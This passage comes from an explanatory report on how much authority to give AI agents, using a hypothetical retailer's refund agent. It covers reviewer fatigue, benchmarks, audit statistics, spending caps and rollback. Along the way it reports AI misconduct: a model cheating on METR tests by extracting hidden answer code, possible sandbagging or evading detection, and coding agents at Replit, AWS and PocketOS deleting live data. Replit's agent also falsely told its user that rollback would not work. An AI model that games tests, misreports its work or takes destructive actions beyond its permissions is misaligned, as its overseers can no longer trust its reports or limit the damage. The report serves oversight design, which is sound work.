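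Claude Code's auto mode let through 116 commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous. Ambiguous cases are probably harder. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents exceeding deliberately ambiguous instructions. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer and blogger Willison accepted that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Later that month, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), he relayed an outside researcher's report of defeating the reviewer.

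The evidence supports using an automated reviewer in place of a person who clicks through dozens of prompts, but it doesn't show that the software is better than a careful person with few decisions to make. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's collection of customer stories, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks every action by hand when working on live infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health who stops auto mode from approving messages to other people. This kind of manual review is useful only if it is rare enough to get the person's full attention.

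### When agents produce more than people can review

An organisation can start with careful reviewers and lose them as the volume of work grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double output per engineer, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts). The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

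Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by changing how it reviewed code.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

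The share of pull requests approved without any comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number with no written comment from a human reviewer rose from about 61 to about 245.

The company's target counted merged pull requests, so it reflected the faster output but not this decline in scrutiny. Quality didn't obviously suffer, since the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, but He and colleagues warn that reversals miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems. Other companies may see smaller changes, because this one was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on AI tools. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that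 AI-assisted output is outpacing human review across organisations.

Familiarity may also weaken review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in public projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, and the study didn't measure code quality directly. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload fits the evidence better, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

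The retailer could face similar time pressure in a busy month. If a sale brings 15,000 requests instead of 10,000 and nobody adds staff, the time for each refund falls from two minutes to 80 seconds. Every refund still has an approval under the same rules, but each approval is weaker evidence that the refund was justified.

He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity alongside output, with targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly. They also advise deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. The retailer could set a maximum number of refunds per approver per hour and let the rest wait. If the queue grew, managers would see that they need more staff or a different level of authority, which they would miss if approvers hurried to keep up.

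### Making human approval work

People pay more attention to each decision when they have fewer to make. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which the user approves a whole plan rather than every step. It also finds that the most common prompts in current products, which show a single raw command, give users the least information. An agent may depart from an approved plan, so the enforcement point should treat the plan as a limit and send any step outside it back to the user.

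A single refund is already a small decision, so the retailer would have to reorganise the work. Suppose a faulty kettle leads to 400 similar claims. A manager could examine the fault, approve refunds for that product and set a total, instead of judging each claim separately. Approvers could then concentrate on large or unusual cases. If rules and an automated reviewer sent them 300 cases a month, spending ten minutes on each would take only 50 hours. The other refunds would be at Level 3, so they would also need that level's limits and random audits.

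An approver also needs to see why the agent wants to act. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing that displaying a permission request doesn't ensure that the user understands it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. For a $240 refund, a useful screen would show:

- the customer's message and photograph;
- the order and any earlier refunds, read directly from the order system;
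- the policy clause that the agent relied on;
- where the money will go, and whether the retailer can get it back.

The screen should show the agent's reasons beside this evidence, not in place of it, because a fluent explanation can mislead people as well as automated reviewers. The retailer could also ask approvers to look at the evidence before they see the agent's recommendation. This follows from the experiments on automation bias, although the retailer should test whether it helps. The screen should offer "can't tell" as well as "approve" and "reject", so that an approver with doubts can pass the case to a colleague without proving that it is fraudulent.

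Even with a well-designed screen, the retailer won't know how many errors approvers catch unless it measures this. It can do so by planting test cases with known answers. Airports already do something similar, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains. Software adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag, then notifies the screener who spots it that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

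Tests matter most when real errors are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as many threats when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. If the refund agent makes serious errors in 0.2% of cases, approvers face an even rarer target. Yu and colleagues suggest checking reviewers who give long unbroken runs of approvals, but at that error rate a run of 500 would often be correct:

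0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

A run of 500 refunds may contain no serious error. Approving them all is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer is careless, but approving several planted frauds is strong evidence.

Suppose that the finance controller's staff plant 50 bad refunds in a month and approvers reject 30 of them, a catch rate of 60%. If the approvers also reject 12 genuine serious errors, the agent probably made about 20:

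12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 errors, of which about 8 got through.

This estimate is rough because, with 50 test cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. It also assumes that the planted cases are about as hard to spot as the agent's real mistakes. Staff can make the planted cases realistic by copying errors from past audits, and should include ambiguous claims as well as obvious frauds.

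The payment system must refuse to pay a planted refund even if someone approves it, and the log must label it as a test so that it doesn't count against the agent's raw success rate. Approvers should know that tests occur, though not when. If managers use the results to punish individuals, approvers may protect themselves by rejecting honest customers' refunds, so the retailer should also track how many good refunds they reject.

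Planted cases measure approvers' performance better than they improve it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce missed targets, including working in pairs and forcing people to slow down. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people screen each image. If the retailer's tests show a low catch rate, more tests alone are unlikely to raise it, and the retailer will have to give its approvers fewer cases, better evidence or more time.

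## How much evidence a higher level needs

The retailer can move its refund agent to Level 3 once it has good reason to believe that serious errors are rare. The evidence could come from general benchmarks, tests on the retailer's own past cases, shadow running (the agent makes decisions that aren't carried out), supervised operation at Level 2, or audit samples. Evidence from the later sources in this list is generally gathered in conditions closer to those in which the agent would pay refunds alone, and takes longer to collect.

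### Why a benchmark score is not enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare models. One of the most widely cited comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people on most of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a "time horizon" for each model. The 50% horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which METR predicts an 80% success rate.

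*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The leading model's 80% horizon at about that time was 1 hour 10 minutes. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% therefore cut the length of task a model could handle to about a tenth. Even 80% reliability would be useless for refunds, since the agent would get 2,000 of its 10,000 monthly cases wrong.

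METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. It would need many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. A rough extrapolation shows how far that range lies from the data. METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, and on a logarithmic scale of task length the curve has the form:

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here p(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β (beta) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Horizons of 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80% give a β of about 0.6, which puts predicted success at 99% only for tasks of about 20 seconds or less. That figure is an extrapolation and not to be taken literally, but it shows why a long 50% horizon is no evidence of 99.9% reliability on short tasks.

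Even the 50% figures are imprecise for the strongest models. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, and METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. They changed for the same models when METR (2026) introduced a new task suite in January, though they generally stayed within the earlier confidence intervals.

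A refund also differs from a coding task. METR's tasks are self-contained and software can score them, whereas deciding whether a photograph shows a broken kettle takes some judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remained weaker where the work required judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful.

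Reliability varies widely even within one company's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involve launching them, and 25% of those that involve writing the code that runs finished models. Averaging these rates would mislead anyone deciding which tasks to delegate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks overstate what agents can do in real workplaces, and METR agrees that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. The retailer can reasonably use a benchmark to choose which models to try, but not to decide which one may pay refunds.

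### From past cases to live refunds

The retailer could test the agent on its own cases by taking 500 past refund requests, removing the decisions and running the agent on them in a sandbox. Someone should check the old decisions first, because the agent would otherwise lose marks for disagreeing with clerks' mistakes. The World Economic Forum wants sandbox tests to include ambiguous requests, missing information, failing tools and deliberate attacks, and wants the agent to perform consistently over repeated runs. A test set with many hard cases is good for finding faults, but the agent's error rate on it is not the rate that customers would experience.

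In shadow running, the agent receives live requests alongside staff and records what it would have done, but its decisions don't affect payments. Staff decide each case without seeing the agent's answer. Software then compares the two decisions, and an independent person settles any disagreements. If the agent and staff disagree on 3% of 10,000 monthly requests, that person has 300 cases to examine. Cases where they agree still need a random check, since the same forged photograph can deceive both a clerk and an agent.

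Shadow running measures the agent's raw success rate directly because nobody corrects the agent's decisions. It can't show how customers would respond to them. A customer might argue with a refusal or send a second photograph, but that conversation never happens in a shadow run. Supervised operation at Level 2 includes these conversations, although its results also reflect the approvers' corrections.

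An audit sample avoids this problem if auditors grade the agent's original proposals, not the refunds approvers let through. Software should pick the cases at random after the agent has submitted its proposals, so that neither the agent nor the approvers know which ones auditors will see. Auditors should reach their own verdict before they see anyone else's. The sample should also come from the cases the new grant would cover, here refunds of up to $200. At Level 3, staff can keep using the same procedure on refunds the agent has already paid.

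### The rule of three

Suppose that auditors check n refunds and find no serious errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. To claim fewer than 1 serious error in 1,000, the retailer needs about 3,000 cases without one.

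If auditors find one serious error, the calculation uses the chance of finding at most one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 4.74/n

The retailer then needs about 4,740 cases. The table shows how long it would take to collect them from 10,000 refunds a month.

| Serious errors found | Cases needed to claim fewer than 1 in 1,000 | Time with a 5% sample | Time with a 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
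| 0 | 3,000 | 6 months | 6 weeks |
| 1 | 4,740 | 9 to 10 months | 10 weeks |
| 2 | 6,300 | 12 to 13 months | 14 weeks |

The 95% means that if the retailer tested many agents that each made 1 serious error in 1,000 cases, about 5% of them would pass by luck. Good agents can also fail. An agent that makes 1 serious error in 5,000 cases has only a 55% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without any.

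Auditing a larger sample each week finishes the work sooner without raising its total cost. If each audit takes five minutes at $30 an hour, 3,000 audits cost $7,500 whether they take six weeks or six months. The faster schedule could let the retailer stop paying for approvals four and a half months earlier, saving up to $45,000. However, six weeks of audits in spring would include no Christmas returns.

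This assumes that auditors notice every serious error. If they notice only half, an agent that makes 1 error in 1,000 appears to make 1 in 2,000, so the retailer needs about 6,000 clean cases. That takes a year with a 5% sample or three months with a 20% sample. Planted cases can measure how many errors auditors miss, as they do for approvers.

A good overall result can also hide a high error rate in one type of refund. If 2% of refunds involve gift cards, a sample of 3,000 contains about 60 of them, and finding no errors in those 60 shows only that their error rate is probably below 5%. The retailer can sample these refunds more heavily or leave them at Level 2.

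The number of cases needed depends mainly on the target error rate. By the retailer's earlier calculation, approval costs more than it saves once the rate of serious errors falls below about 1.7%, and about 180 cases without a serious error would be enough to show that. The finance controller may still want a rate of 1 in 1,000, because the calculation left out customers who never come back. But the retailer spends up to $10,000 a month on approvals while it waits, so the controller should be able to explain what the stricter target is worth.

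### Raw and corrected success rates

The easiest figure to collect at Level 2 is the share of paid refunds that are correct. Suppose 0.1% of them are bad, or about 10 a month. The agent might make serious errors in 0.1% of cases while its approvers catch none, or in 1% of cases while they catch 90%. If the retailer removed approval, bad refunds would stay at 10 a month in the first case but rise to 100 in the second.

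Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this problem masking. Let σ_raw be the raw success rate and σ_corr the corrected rate, which is the share of outputs that are right after review. If a reviewer sees every output and catches a fraction c of the errors, then:

σ_corr = σ_raw + (1 − σ_raw) × c

The masking index is M = σ_corr ÷ σ_raw. In Azevedo's example, σ_raw is 0.667 and c is 0.70, so σ_corr is 0.90 and M is 1.35. The system therefore appears 35% more competent than the agent. In Azevedo's simulations, policies that relied on the corrected rate gave agents 36% too much authority.

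The example exaggerates the reviewer's effect. Azevedo estimates the raw rate from records that lose weight as they age, and in this case the estimate drifts towards zero, although the simulated agent succeeds 80% of the time. With 0.80 in the formulas, σ_corr is 0.94 and M is only 1.18.

The index is also a poor alarm for an agent that is usually right. With a raw error rate of 1% and approvers who catch 90% of errors, M is 1.009, which looks harmless although bad refunds would rise tenfold without approval. The retailer would do better to compare error rates:

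(1 − σ_raw) ÷ (1 − σ_corr) = 1 ÷ (1 − c) = 10

Azevedo's formula for review capacity is more useful. To deliver a target success rate q, reviewers must check at least this share of the outputs:

(q − σ_raw) ÷ ((1 − σ_raw) × c)

Suppose the agent is right 99.8% of the time, approvers catch 60% of errors, and the retailer wants 99.9% of refunds to be correct. Approvers would have to check 83% of cases, so the retailer couldn't reach its target at Level 3. The formula assumes that approvers don't select cases by risk. If they could pick out the risky ones, they would need to check fewer.

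Azevedo tested the model in simulations built on its own assumptions and in a reconstructed software workflow of 2,400 items. In the model, every outcome is either right or wrong, the reviewer's catch rate is fixed, and agents never adapt to the reviewer. A fixed catch rate is doubtful because people's attention fades over a long session. These limits weaken the detailed advice on where to place reviewers, but not the case for basing authority on the raw rate, which follows from simple arithmetic.

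Azevedo suggests measuring the raw rate by grading some outputs before review or running a shadow channel. Either method can fail if the agent sees corrections. For example, an approver's "wrong customer" note might remain in the conversation when the agent tries again. The second proposal is then partly the approver's work, so auditors should grade the first.

### Errors that come in groups

The rule of three treats every case as independent, but an agent's errors tend to cluster. METR found that, on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the refund agent ten times on each of 300 test cases is therefore much weaker evidence than running it once on each of 3,000 cases. If the result for each case never varied, the upper bound would be 1% instead of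 0.1%.

Live refunds can cluster by product, customer or week. Suppose that they come in groups of m, and that ρ (rho) measures how alike the outcomes within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. A sample of n refunds is then worth roughly this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 3,000 refunds in groups of five and a ρ of 0.25, the sample is equivalent to 1,500 independent cases, so the upper bound doubles to 0.2%. The retailer can reduce the problem by spreading the sample over many products and weeks, and should use the effective number of cases in its calculations. These steps account only for groups already identified. If the model misreads a type of receipt that the retailer has not yet started using, the sample will not reveal it.

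### Fraudsters who look for failures

An audit sample covers only the requests that customers sent during the audit. Fraudsters try different messages until one works and then repeat it, so an agent that made no errors in 3,000 audited cases may still fail every time on a new trick. Moving to Level 3 could also attract more fraudsters, once word spreads that nobody checks small refunds before payment.

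The remedy is to pay skilled testers to attack the agent and record how much effort each successful attack takes. If they break it in an hour, the agent isn't ready, even if its audits found no problems. If they fail after two weeks, the retailer knows only that these testers couldn't break it with the methods they tried. Attack tests can therefore justify refusing a higher level more easily than granting one, and the retailer still needs limits that hold when the agent is fooled.

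### Looking at the results too often

Suppose that the finance controller plans to approve Level 3 after 3,000 clean cases, or after 4,740 cases if there is one error. Either rule alone would pass an agent that makes 1 serious error in 1,000 only 5% of the time. Used together, they pass it about 7.6% of the time, because the agent gets two chances. Restarting the count after each error is worse. Every restart gives the same agent another 5% chance, which adds up to 40% over ten attempts:

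1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Before the audit, the controller should decide when staff will look at the results and what would count as a pass, and divide the 5% risk between the looks. With 2.5% for each of two looks, the retailer needs about 3,690 clean cases at the first, or 5,570 cases with at most one error at the second. This keeps the overall risk at 5% or less as long as everyone follows the plan, which is hard if a manager can watch a live dashboard and propose the change after a good week. Staff can still check the results daily for signs of trouble, because reducing an agent's authority early does not make it easier for a bad agent to pass.

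### New versions of the model

The World Economic Forum wants test evidence to be labelled with the exact configuration that produced it. Under a strict reading, an organisation would have to start collecting evidence again whenever the supplier changes the model. If that happens every four months, a retailer that audits 500 refunds a month never accumulates more than 2,000 cases. The retailer can ask the supplier to keep the old version available, but that only postpones the change.

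A better remedy is to keep the audited cases and run the new version on them in shadow. Auditors have already established the right answers to 3,000 requests, so they need to examine only the cases where the new version's answer differs. If the new version makes no serious errors, the rule of three applies to it too, provided nobody used those cases to improve its prompt.

The replay covers only the conversations that the old version had. The new version might ask a different question and get a reply that isn't in the records. Old cases also become less representative as products and frauds change. A new version therefore still needs a period of live audits, but the replay can catch an obvious decline in days.

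### Agents that recognise a test

Models sometimes find ways to pass a test without doing the task. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the model's estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and that METR considers none of the estimates reliable. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's summary before publication.

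A model might also recognise a test and behave better during it than in ordinary use. The Decoder quotes METR's concern that a future model with fewer visible faults might have "learned to evade detection". The World Economic Forum lists the opposite behaviour, deliberate underperformance during evaluation, among the warning signs that should trigger an investigation.

To prevent cheating, the retailer can keep the answers and the scoring software where the agent can't read them. Random audits of live refunds help with the problem of the agent recognising tests, because it can't tell which refunds will be audited when it decides them. The retailer can also compare test results with audit results. If the agent makes no serious errors in 1,000 constructed tests but eight in 1,000 audited refunds, the tests are a poor guide, though perhaps only because they were too easy.

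Live audits at Level 2 can't rule out that the agent will behave differently once people stop approving its actions. The payment system stores the level, so the retailer can remove the most obvious clue to the change by giving the agent the same prompt at both levels. The agent might still infer the change from how quickly payments go through. Auditors should therefore check a larger share of refunds in the first weeks of Level 3 and compare the error rate with the Level 2 rate.

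### Losses too rare to count

An agent can have a low error rate and still expose the retailer to large losses. Suppose that once every two years a fault or an organised fraud costs the retailer a full day's limit of $30,000. That averages $1,250 a month, about twice the $600 that ordinary errors would cost at a rate of 1 in 1,000. A six-month audit has a 78% chance of containing no such event. By the rule of three, the retailer would need about six years without such an event to claim that these events happen less often than once every two years.

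Developers of self-driving cars face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far the cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers caused or suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death:

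n = ln(1 − 0.95) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by then. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries are much easier to study. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough, which the fleet could drive in roughly two months.

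Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't show that autonomous vehicles are safe enough in terms of deaths, and that developers also need other methods. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, a researcher who revisited the problem with colleagues asks how much test driving adds to developers' existing confidence. This is more realistic because developers take precautions before putting a car on the road. For the retailer, earlier evidence equivalent to 1,000 clean cases would reduce the number still needed from 3,000 to 2,000. But a team that wants approval can claim it was already confident, so the finance controller should count only evidence that someone can check, such as shadow decisions by the same version of the agent.

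Aviation found a way to use common failures as evidence about rare ones. Authorities limit how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from an airport where it could land on one engine, and they allowed longer distances in stages as engine-failure records and operating experience improved. The danger is that the second engine fails before the aircraft lands. If each engine fails at a rate of λ (lambda) per hour and a diversion takes T hours, the risk for each hour of flight is roughly:

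2 × λ × λ × T = 2λ²T

Suppose that an engine fails once in 100,000 hours and a diversion takes two hours. Double failures would then occur about 4 times in 10 billion flight hours, which is far too rare to measure directly. Single failures are common enough to count, since a fleet whose engines run for 10 million hours in total would have about 100. A falling failure rate can therefore justify a longer diversion. If the diversion time triples, the risk of a double failure stays the same when the failure rate falls by about 42%.

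The retailer can break its own worst case into parts in the same way. It loses a full day's limit only if the agent falls for a trick, the payment rules let the refunds through, and monitoring misses them. The retailer can test each of these failures separately, and far more often than all three would occur together.

Multiplying the results is safe only if the parts fail independently. A mechanic who makes the same mistake on both engines invalidates the aviation calculation, and an automated reviewer built on the same model as the agent may be fooled by the same trick. In aviation, many airlines flew the same engines and could pool their experience, but the retailer can use little evidence from other companies' agents.

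## Spending limits, rollback and emergency stops

Some losses are too rare to measure with any audit the retailer could afford, but it can still cap the size of each loss in advance. If it can bear a loss of that size, it can justify giving the agent some authority without first proving that the agent is reliable.

### Calculating exposure

Exposure, the most the retailer can lose before it stops a faulty agent, is the product of three numbers:

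exposure = actions per hour × hours to notice and stop × largest loss per action

The agent handles 10,000 refunds a month, which is about 333 a day or 14 an hour. In the worst case, a fault makes every refund wrong and as large as the $200 limit allows:

333 × $200 ≈ $66,700 if the retailer takes a day to notice and stop it

13.9 × $200 ≈ $2,800 if it takes an hour

The agent is equally unreliable in both cases, but the retailer finds out sooner in the second. The same formula can be used to calculate how long the retailer has to notice and stop a fault. If the finance controller will accept a loss of $5,000 from any one fault, the retailer has 1 hour and 48 minutes. Halving the limit to $100 doubles that time.

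The error rate still matters when limits cap the loss from a sudden fault. An agent with the 5% error rate considered earlier would cost the retailer $30,000 a month while staying well below its limits. The retailer therefore needs audits to catch steady errors, in addition to the limits.

### Limits on totals and rates

The calculation assumes that a faulty agent works at its normal speed. A program stuck in a loop, or an organised fraud, could produce ten times as many refunds, and each one would still pass the $200 test. The grant's $30,000 daily cap limits the total refunded in this case.

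| Time to notice and stop | $200 limit, normal rate | $200 limit, ten times the rate | Ten times the rate with the daily cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $2,800 | $27,800 | $27,800 |
| 1 day | $66,700 | $666,700 | $30,000 |
| 1 week | $466,700 | $4.7 million | $210,000 |

The daily cap makes no difference in the first hour, so the retailer might add an hourly cap of $3,000, compared with an hourly average of about $830. If the daily total resets at midnight, a fault that starts late in the evening can use two days' allowance within a few hours. Applying the daily cap to the total over the previous 24 hours prevents this. The payment system must also reserve each amount before paying it. Otherwise, if two $200 refunds arrive together, the system could check both against a total of $29,800 and approve both, exceeding the cap.

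Caps sometimes block legitimate transactions. In a month with 15,000 requests, refunds average $30,000 a day, so they would reach the cap on about half the days. Refunds beyond the cap should go to an approver, and the controller can raise the cap before a planned sale.

A rate limit counts actions instead of dollars, which helps when an action has no obvious price, such as reading a customer's file. It fails if it applies to each copy of the agent separately, because ten copies can then do ten times as much. It also doesn't stop slow losses. A fraudster who obtains one $200 refund an hour adds only $4,800 to a normal day's refunds, which stays within the daily cap, but takes $144,000 in a month. A 5% audit sample would include about eight of those refunds in the first week.

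### Sandboxes and the Replit deletion

A sandbox keeps an agent's work separate from live systems. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit without this separation, which allowed the agent to delete his live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The agent was under a code freeze, an order to leave live systems alone, but evidently no software enforced it.

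The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, meaning a return to an earlier saved state, wouldn't work. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". Prevention had failed, and recovery succeeded only because Lemkin didn't rely on the agent's claim. Staff need a recovery procedure that they can follow without the agent's advice.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted live data. He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit now says its agent can't modify the production database. However, publishing an app also applies changes in the development database's structure to the live one, including deleted columns and tables. A sandbox therefore protects the live system only until someone publishes the work, so a person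 should check for deletions at that point.

### Staged release and the AWS interruption

Staged release gives an agent a small share of the work and increases it in steps. If the refund agent starts with 5% of cases, a day's exposure at the normal rate falls from $66,700 to about $3,300. The method fails when the first stage contains too few unusual cases. If gift cards make up 2% of refunds, a 5% release includes only about ten of them a month. The method also fails if managers pick easy cases for the first stage or increase the agent's share on a fixed date regardless of the results.

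Dividing a system into compartments also limits damage. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs its services in 39 separate regions, and an outage in December 2025 affected one service in one region. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Reuters, the outage lasted 13 hours, and engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes when it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

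Amazon blames user error. It says someone had misconfigured the role under which the work ran, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. The Stack quotes the company as saying that an engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, which made this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon also says the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, and led to no customer inquiries. A senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that there had been two outages, in which engineers let the agent work without intervention, and called them "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false, but The Decoder reports a narrower denial, that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

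The two explanations of the December event are compatible. The role made the deletion possible and, if the Financial Times is right, the tool chose to carry it out. Amazon is right that a person with that role could have done the same damage, but an engineer might not have deleted the environment to solve the problem. Narrower permissions or a check before destructive changes could have prevented the deletion, and Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems. The damage stayed within one service and one region, so the compartments appear to have worked.

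### Delayed commitment

A delay between a command and its effect gives people time to cancel it. The hosting company Railway already delayed deletions by 48 hours when customers requested them through its website, but carried them out immediately when software sent the command. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent sent that command and deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the founder's post in Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), so nobody could have pressed a stop button in time.

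A week later, Railway (2026) extended the 48-hour delay to commands from software. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes the company's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast".

The retailer could hold each refund for four hours before sending the money, which few customers would notice because card refunds often take days anyway. Only the time beyond the delay then counts towards exposure:

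exposure = actions per hour × (hours to notice and stop − hours of delay) × largest loss per action

With a four-hour delay on refunds, a fault that the retailer stops after six hours would cost up to $5,600 instead of $16,700, and one stopped within four hours would cost nothing. But the delay doesn't help if nobody examines the refunds while they wait, if stopping the agent leaves the payment queue running, or if another route bypasses the delay, as happened at Railway.

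### Snapshots and compensating transactions

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system that people can restore later. Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, says that when a user previews an earlier version of an app, Neon recreates the database as it stood at that moment, and Replit loads the matching code and agent memory. If the memory were not restored too, the agent might rely on changes that no longer exist.

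Snapshots are kept for a limited time. Replit's *Data recovery* lists seven days of history for production databases on one of Replit's plans, so a fault that corrupts records slowly could continue until every good snapshot has expired. Snapshots can also be deleted along with the original data. At PocketOS, the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable, although Railway later recovered the data. Organisations should therefore keep at least one copy that the agent's credentials can't access.

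Restoring a snapshot doesn't bring back money either. *Revisable by Design* (2026) holds that people can always roll back an agent's memory, but can only partly roll back its effects on the world. If the retailer restores yesterday's refund records, today's payments disappear from the records while customers keep the money, so the agent may pay them again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, lists such duplicate actions among the most serious recovery failures. Only 27 of the 435 works it coded provide any rollback mechanism.

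For effects outside the agent's own system, engineers use compensating transactions, which are new actions that cancel earlier ones. Cancelling a flight compensates for booking it. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, built software that does this for agents:

1. It logs every tool call and its result.
2. If a call fails for a temporary reason, it tries again.
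3. If that doesn't work, it looks for another tool that could do the same job.
4. If it finds none, it goes back through the log and reverses the completed actions, with later steps reversed before the ones they depended on.

In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the correct response was to cancel the first two. The rollback software succeeded in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with the stronger GPT-5.4. Agents without the software failed every run. Three runs are too few to rank the models, but failures on such a simple case are a reason to test a rollback before relying on it.

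An AI system can also make too many reversals. When Perera and colleagues removed the usual limits from a rival system, SagaLLM, it made 34,000 unnecessary reversals in a single scheduling task. They had to modify SagaLLM's code to run it, so the original might behave differently. The retailer should still cap reversals, as it does refunds.

When the software of Perera and colleagues can't find a way to reverse an action, it treats the action as having had no side effects, which is a risky default. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a safer rule, in which people sort actions beforehand into those that software can reverse fully, partly or not at all, and the last group needs explicit permission. The paper also notes that one agent's rollback may have to be coordinated with others. For example, if a warehouse agent has already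 restocked a returned kettle, cancelling the refund won't by itself correct the records.

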